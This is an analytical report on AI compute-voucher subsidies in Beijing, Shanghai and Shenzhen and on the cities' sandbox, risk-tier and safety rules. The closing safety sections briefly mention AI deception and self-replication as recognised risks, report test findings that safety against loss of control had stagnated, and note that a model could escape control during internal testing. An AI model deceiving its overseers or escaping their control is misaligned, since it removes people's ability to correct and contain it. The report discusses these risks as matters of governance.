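In Beijing and Shanghai, the renter normally pays the full bill first and claims part of it back. Beijing's applicants need contracts, invoices and records of the computing they used. Beijing's 2026 round covers computing delivered between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026. The 2025 round covered computing from as early as 21 May 2024, so some firms had probably gone more than a year without any reimbursement.

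Shanghai's districts take claims in shorter cycles. Qingpu took claims for September's bills from 1 to 23 October 2026. The Zhangjiang AI town, in Pudong, took applications for its second-quarter vouchers for one week in July. According to its notice, *关于2026年第2季度张江AI创新小镇“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”专项政策受理工作的通知* (2026), a company must be registered, operate and pay tax inside the town, and it loses the money if it moves its registration away before payment.

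In Shenzhen, the computing provider waits for the city's subsidy instead of the renter. The renter signs a contract with a provider on the city's approved list and applies to the innovation bureau for a voucher, which covers part of the bill. The renter pays the rest. After finishing the service, the provider claims the voucher's value from the city. In the first claim round of 2026, providers applied between 13 March and 13 April, and the bureau set 60 working days for processing (深圳市科技创新局, 2026). This helps young companies because they never have to find the full sum, as long as the provider accepts late payment.

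Beijing has also been trying to remove the wait for subsidies. In July 2026 the Economic-Technological Development Area launched a platform that discounts the use of AI models by up to 65% at purchase, and officials said compute vouchers would follow. Beijing Youth Daily listed slow payment and complicated applications among the obstacles the platform was meant to remove. Beijing Daily reported in November that the Zhongguancun park in Yanqing district now offers discounts of up to 50% in the same way. A draft plan in Haidian district would instead fund a shared computing laboratory, which would receive up to 27 million yuan in advance in its first year and serve at least 30 projects a year.

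### A worked example

Suppose a company rents 10 million or 30 million yuan of eligible computing power in one year from an unrelated supplier. The table shows the most it could receive from each scheme, in millions of yuan, if it meets the conditions and the budget has not run out.

| Scheme | Rate and limit | 10m bill | 30m bill | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2024 | 20%, limit 2m | 2 | 2 | Software or manufacturing firm |
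| Beijing, 2025 | 20%, limit 30m | 0 | 6 | General AI agents; other tracks need 80m of computing |
| Beijing, 2026: priority projects | 20%, limit 5m | 0 | 5 | Contracts of at least 20m |
| Beijing, 2026: open source | 20%, limit 1m | 1 | 1 | Project chosen by the city |
| Beijing, 2026: newly filed models | 10%, limit 0.3m | 0.3 | 0.3 | Filed or registered since January 2026 |
| Beijing, 2026: research institutes | 50%, limit 30m | 5 | 15 | Not open to ordinary companies |
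| Beijing science commission, 2026 | 25%, limit 0.5m | 0.5 | 0.5 | Small technology firm in a recognised incubator |
| Beijing development area, 2026 | 30%, limit 20m | 3 | 9 | Operates in the area; AI chips only |
| Zhongguancun Science City draft | 50%, limit 20m | 5 | 15 | Domestic compute |
| Shanghai, 2023 | 10%, no stated limit | 1 | 3 | Capacity under city scheduling |
| Shanghai, 2025: city share | 30%, no stated limit | 3 | 9 | City approval |
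| Shanghai, 2025: city and district | 100%, no stated limit | 10 | 30 | At most one year; favours young, small firms |
| Shanghai "AI towns" | 100%, limit 1m | 1 | 1 | Based in the town |
| Qingpu district, Shanghai, 2026 | 30%, limit 15m | 3 | 9 | Research and development |
| Shenzhen, 2024 | 50%, limit 3m | 3 | 3 | Limit of 2m for larger companies |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 50%, limit 10m | 5 | 10 | Provider on the city's list |
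| Shenzhen, 2025: start-ups | 60%, limit 10m | 6 | 10 | Company under one year old |

This comparison omits Shanghai's manufacturing subsidy because Yicai Global gives its limit of 40 million yuan but no percentage. Shanghai's 100% rate is a legal maximum, and a company that can incur a 30 million yuan bill is unlikely to be the kind of small, early-stage company the policy is meant for.

For an established company that spends 10 million yuan on renting computing power, Shenzhen's current city scheme offers the most, at 5 million yuan. Shanghai's offers 3 million and Beijing's at most 1 million. Shenzhen's subsidy stops rising once rent reaches 20 million yuan, so its lead over Shanghai shrinks above that level. Above about 33 million yuan, Shanghai's 30% subsidy would be worth more, unless officials set a limit per firm in the application rules.

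District money can change this order. If the district allows it, a company in Beijing's development area with a 30 million yuan computing bill might combine 5 million from the city with 9 million from the district. The total of 14 million would be just under the city's overall limit of 50%.

### Money paid and capacity used

The best evidence of actual spending comes from Beijing. Zhang Jinrui, an official at the economy bureau, said in January 2026 that the city had allocated more than 700 million yuan in computing subsidies since 2023. The subsidies had cut the computing costs of nearly 100 firms by more than 15%, according to China Daily.

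CGTN (2026), reporting on the same briefing, gave the amount as 7 billion yuan, which is almost certainly an error. That would average about 70 million yuan per firm, more than twice the most any firm could have received from the 2024 and 2025 rounds combined. A total of 700 million yuan gives an average of about 7 million.

The known figures for Shanghai and Shenzhen are budgets, which are weak evidence of how much companies have claimed. GMT8 Press reports that Shanghai allocates 1 billion yuan of compute vouchers a year. That is the sum of the city's 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for using models and 100 million for training data, so the figure probably combines three kinds of voucher.

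Zhang also said that Beijing's subsidies had raised the use of its computing capacity to over 85%. The subsidies may not explain the increase, however, because demand was growing anyway. Qiao Zhongliang, who runs an AI company, told Beijing Business Today that the whole company used about 4 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process) a month at the start of 2026. By November, Qiao alone was using 150 billion a month, and about 80% of the company's spending went on computing and data.

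Outside Beijing, there are signs of spare computing capacity in the wrong places. Huanqiu reported in April 2026 that analysts at GF Securities, a Chinese broker, argued that adding supply had not matched it better to demand. The industry ministry is exploring "compute banks", where companies could deposit idle capacity for others to use, which suggests that some chips are not fully used. None of this shows how much capacity is wasted nationally, and the evidence of duplicated building is mostly indirect, such as Beijing's complaint about its scattered data centres.

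### Vouchers and competition between cities

With vouchers, a city pays only when somebody rents computing power, whereas a city that builds a computing centre bears the loss if nobody uses it. Vouchers also let users choose their supplier, at least from an approved list, and can reach companies too small to negotiate a discount. These are good reasons to prefer vouchers to more construction, particularly where existing capacity is unused.

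How well the subsidies work depends on their rules. Beijing's 2025 round gave no help to a company with a 10 million yuan bill, and reimbursing companies after they have paid favours those that already have cash. Where chips are scarce, suppliers may raise prices and keep part of the subsidy. Beijing tries to limit this by requiring market prices. It also bans purchases from related suppliers, which makes it harder for two companies in one group to bill each other for unneeded computing.

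A more basic objection is that cities bid against each other for the same companies. A voucher that only moves a developer from Beijing to Shenzhen gives China no more AI, though taxpayers still pay for it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing its translation of the Qianhai measures, notes that local governments often compete with one another by offering such subsidies. Tom's Hardware lists voucher schemes in Chengdu, Ningbo, Henan and Shandong as well as in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Hangzhou raised its yearly vouchers to 250 million yuan in July 2024, and the next year the city government (杭州市, 2025) proposed making Hangzhou the country's low-cost location for computing.

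Officials in Beijing watch what other cities offer. When Haidian proposed cheap office space for AI start-ups, its drafting note cited rent cuts in Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Suzhou and warned that companies sensitive to rent were leaving the area. The same reasoning would apply to computing. The conditions on some vouchers also suggest that officials worry about losing companies. Applicants in Beijing's 2024 round had to promise to keep their company in the city for five years.

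Competition is clearly part of the motive, but not all of it. Beijing cut the most a company could get from its city voucher from 30 million yuan in 2025 to 5 million in 2026, which is odd for a city trying to outbid others. In July 2026 it promised to increase support through compute vouchers and encouraged districts to try vouchers for tokens. It is unknown whether many developers have moved for a voucher. The sums are probably too small to determine where a large developer locates, since even Shenzhen's maximum of 10 million yuan would cover only a tenth of a 100 million yuan training bill.

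## What do the cities' rules say about trial schemes and safety?

Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulation permits trials of low-risk products that have no Chinese standard yet. The other trial schemes in the three cities are vaguer and mostly commit officials to "explore" lighter supervision. Shanghai and Shenzhen have more detailed safety rules than Beijing, mainly about harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and consumer fraud. Their regulations set no test for whether an advanced model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control.

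### The trial schemes

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, with some ordinary rules relaxed. A firm that wants to use one needs to know who may enter, which rules no longer apply and who decides.

Article 44 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022) allows tests, experiments and pilot projects for low-risk AI products and services that lack a national or local standard, provided they meet advanced international standards or specifications. It excludes areas involving national security, the public interest and people's personal safety.

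A company with a new translation earpiece could probably use Article 44, but the maker of a surgical robot could not, because a fault might injure a patient. The article does not name the body that judges whether a product is low-risk. The city's industry bureau is the obvious candidate, because the regulation makes it the main overseer of the AI industry. The "public interest" exclusion is so broad that an official could use it to refuse almost any product.

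Article 65 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022) requires the city government and its departments to "explore" sandbox regulation, but sets no entry conditions for a sandbox. The article also allows products of low or medium risk to go into trial use after disclosure, with most of the supervision coming later. City departments may also draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish. Officials would instead criticise the firm, give it guidance or call it in for a talk.

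China's Administrative Penalty Law already exempts firms from penalties for minor violations that they correct in time and that do no harm. A Shanghai list would therefore mainly make this leniency more predictable, and the acts on it would still be illegal.

In Shanghai, physical products have a clearer route to a trial than large models do. Article 50 calls for trials in Pudong of commercial self-driving vehicles, AI medical devices, AI-assisted drugs, drones and unmanned ships. A separate article assigns the detailed rules for road tests to the city's economy, transport and police departments, but no comparable article covers chatbots.

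In its AI support measures, the Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau undertakes to explore two schemes for the Qianhai zone. A "supervisory sandbox" would give firms permission in advance. The "non-prosecution of compliant enterprises" would let a company suspected of a crime avoid indictment if it shows within a set time that it has built a robust system for obeying the law. This second scheme would need the cooperation of prosecutors, who decide on indictments in China. The measures took effect on 15 January 2024 and expire in January 2027 unless the bureau renews them.

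Beijing's measure 18 is the vaguest of the four, at least in the Beijing Municipal Government's English version. It provides for piloting inclusive and prudent supervision in "key regions" of Zhongguancun and for helping developers who use secure and dependable tools. The English version is abridged, so the full Chinese text may include details that it omits.

| Scheme | Who may enter | What officials would relax | Who decides |
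|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, measure 18 | Unspecified, in parts of Zhongguancun | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Shanghai, sandbox | Unspecified | Unspecified | City government and its departments |
| Shanghai, trial use | Products of low or medium risk | Checks before launch | City government, in rules it has to write |
| Shanghai, minor violations | Anyone whose violation is on the list | Administrative penalties | City departments |
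| Shenzhen, Article 44 | Low-risk products that meet international standards | The need for a Chinese standard | Unspecified |
| Qianhai, sandbox | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Qianhai, non-prosecution | Suspected firms that become compliant | Criminal indictment | Prosecutors |

None of these clauses exempts a public chatbot from the CAC's security assessment and filing. Shenzhen might be able to use its special-zone power to make a bolder exception, but Article 44 covers only cases where standards are missing.

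The clauses are also not evidence that a trial took place. Proving that would require a list of participants or published results, and a city that has only promised to "explore" a sandbox is not required to produce either.

### Risk tiers

Shanghai and Shenzhen sort AI by risk in almost the same way. Shanghai puts high-risk products on a list and requires a compliance review of whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. Shenzhen requires an advance assessment and risk warning for high-risk applications. For low- and medium-risk AI, both cities call for disclosure beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

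Neither regulation defines "high-risk" or gives examples. Both leave the details to the city government, and neither of the relevant articles sets a deadline.

Shanghai's regulation bars employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI in recruitment. However, a company that sells software for screening job applicants cannot tell from the regulation whether its product is high-risk and needs a review before sale. The same gap weakens Shenzhen's Article 44, because a firm has to know that its product is low-risk before it can rely on the permission.

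The 2022 texts establish a duty to create a tiered system, but a firm would need more detailed rules to know what that system requires of it. The texts cannot show whether the two governments later wrote those rules.

### Ethics committees and prohibited acts

Shanghai's ethics committee is an advisory panel of experts. Its duties include drafting ethical guidelines, assessing the risks of AI in areas such as health and public security, and advising government departments. It can encourage companies to set up their own ethics systems but has no stated power to inspect them.

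Shenzhen's committee has a stronger mandate on paper. Besides publishing guidelines and studying how algorithms affect jobs and rights, it is supposed to "assess and supervise" how local companies apply ethical and security norms. However, the industry bureau handles the committee's daily work and also runs the city's AI promotion plans, so officials responsible for the industry's growth staff the body that checks its conduct. A committee under another department might be more willing to criticise a local company. Both committees are separate from the ethics reviews that national rules require for some research.

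The two regulations also prohibit companies from endangering national security, violating privacy, discriminating against users, using algorithms for unfair pricing or fraud, or misusing "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media. The differences are small. Shanghai also bans discrimination by age or occupation and the use of algorithms for monopolistic conduct. Shenzhen specifically bans products that endanger physical or mental health.

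These lists of prohibited acts probably add little to a company's legal risk, since other laws already ban many of the acts. Shenzhen's regulation creates no penalties of its own for them and instead refers to the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights.

Shenzhen requires more of companies before any harm occurs. AI developers and users must assess how their products could affect national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. If an algorithm affects public decisions, or business that involves the public interest, the provider must explain it in terms that ordinary people can understand. Shanghai only encourages such explanations. Shenzhen sets no format or deadline for the assessments or the explanations, so officials would have trouble proving that a firm had failed to comply.

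### Testing centres and data protection

All three cities planned public facilities for testing AI. Shenzhen's regulation calls for platforms that test whether products work, whether they are secure and reliable, and what ethical risks they carry. Shanghai's 2023 measures add a centre for testing large models, including their security and ethics. The 2022 regulation had already encouraged developers of models involving the public interest to send evaluation reports to city departments. It also suggested that the city might keep a file of tested models.

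Beijing's measure 9, in the technical part of the 21 measures, supports benchmarks, evaluation tools and an open platform that tests models automatically. The English version does not mention safety there. The platform could measure dangerous abilities, but developers would probably use it first to find out how good their models are.

Under Measure 20, on network and data security, the city would clarify who is responsible for protecting data and strengthen the systems for managing it. In Measure 21, it promises a public platform for research ethics and training in conducting ethics reviews. These would help institutes that have to set up review committees under national rules, and may be more useful to a small laboratory than another set of principles.

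Qianhai also supports platforms that test and certify AI for safety and ethical risks. Its measures specify funding amounts for offices, computing centres and vehicles, but not for these platforms.

### Risks from advanced models

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a policy that promises AI 安全 may refer to any of several problems. Content control concerns a model's public output, such as politically forbidden statements. Data security concerns leaks and theft, and product safety concerns injury, fraud or unfair treatment. The word may also cover the risk that people misuse a very capable model, for example in a cyberattack, or lose control of it.

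The cities' rules deal mainly with the first three. Beijing's measures support better data protection and tools for content review, and the acts that Shanghai and Shenzhen prohibit mostly concern products. A model that gave useful help with a biological weapon would clearly fall under the bans on endangering national or public security, but the regulations contain no procedure for finding out before release whether a model could do this.

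National testing has also focused more on content than on dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, described the main technical standard in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Developers had to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96% of those samples had to comply with the content rules. The standard also mentioned deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or weapons as "long-term" risks, but set no concrete measures for them.

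The same report compared local policies on general AI and large models. It looked for seven kinds of measure:

- alignment, meaning work to make models act as people intend
- early warning of risks and disasters
- international cooperation
- supervision before release
- research ethics
- safety or security testing
- watermarks and other ways to trace generated content

Concordia AI concluded that the policies were mainly meant to speed up development, though some also touched on risk foresight, testing and alignment. Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the report. Because the comparison covers Guangdong as a whole, it is only indirect evidence about Shenzhen. It also deals with what governments wrote, which can differ greatly from what they did.

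Concordia AI released a new edition of the report on 14 July 2026, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China*. By then it was also running its own tests of advanced models. In May 2026 it concluded that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These increases make the rules from 2022 and 2023 look dated, since they were written with much weaker models in mind.

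### The safety laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing

Shanghai's government established an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, and Beijing's established one that September. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) compared them to other countries' national AI safety institutes. China had no national institute at the time. Early in 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of any activity by the Shanghai laboratory since its founding.

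The new Shanghai laboratory is easy to confuse with Shanghai AI Lab, an older, state-backed research institute with a much clearer record. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes the institute's SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that includes more than 200 on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, malware and psychological manipulation. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab also published a strategy for reducing the risks of advanced models, along with results from its own tests, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

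Shanghai therefore has people who can test for dangerous abilities. This expertise can't easily be credited to the city's 2022 regulation or 2023 measures, because the institute does its own research and worked with Concordia AI on the 2025 project. Concordia AI is also the source of much of the English-language information about Chinese safety work, so it is sometimes describing its own collaborators.

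### Aspirations or a start on real supervision?

The cities' safety provisions can be read as mostly aspirations, since most of them require little action. Officials are to "explore" sandboxes, the regulations do not define the risk tiers, and Shanghai only encourages developers to submit test reports.

Ng argues for a more hopeful reading, based mainly on the national system. Developers already have to assess their own models and submit the results when they register. If regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could add that subject to the assessment without designing a new system. Municipal testing centres and trained ethics staff would make the change easier because they could run the tests and interpret the results. Ng also thinks local policies may foreshadow national ones, although the central government has so far mostly moved first on large models.

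Part of this argument has held up well. Regulators get access to a public model before its launch, which many governments would struggle to get. They also seem to be developing the worries Ng had in mind. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

Access is only useful if the examiners know what to look for and can act on what they find. Checking a chatbot's answers for forbidden content takes only a list of questions and someone to read the replies, but finding out whether a model can help a skilled attacker takes specialists in the attacker's field and often days of work. In 2026 the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* judged that China still had no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of the most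 advanced models. A municipal laboratory could supply the expertise, but founding one does not give it the authority to stop a release.

Filing also comes too late for some risks, because it covers only public services and a model could escape control or be stolen while its developer is still testing it internally. Shenzhen's duty to assess risks covers research as well as finished products, so it could in theory apply to this earlier stage. The city would have to specify which models need an assessment, what the developer must test and who sees the results.

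The sceptical reading is stronger for the rules, and the hopeful one for the testing skills developing around them. So far, companies publish little that would let outsiders check either reading. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and just nine had results available by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately. Seven of the nine developers are headquartered in Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen, where city officials could require companies to publish safety results as a condition of the subsidies the cities already pay.
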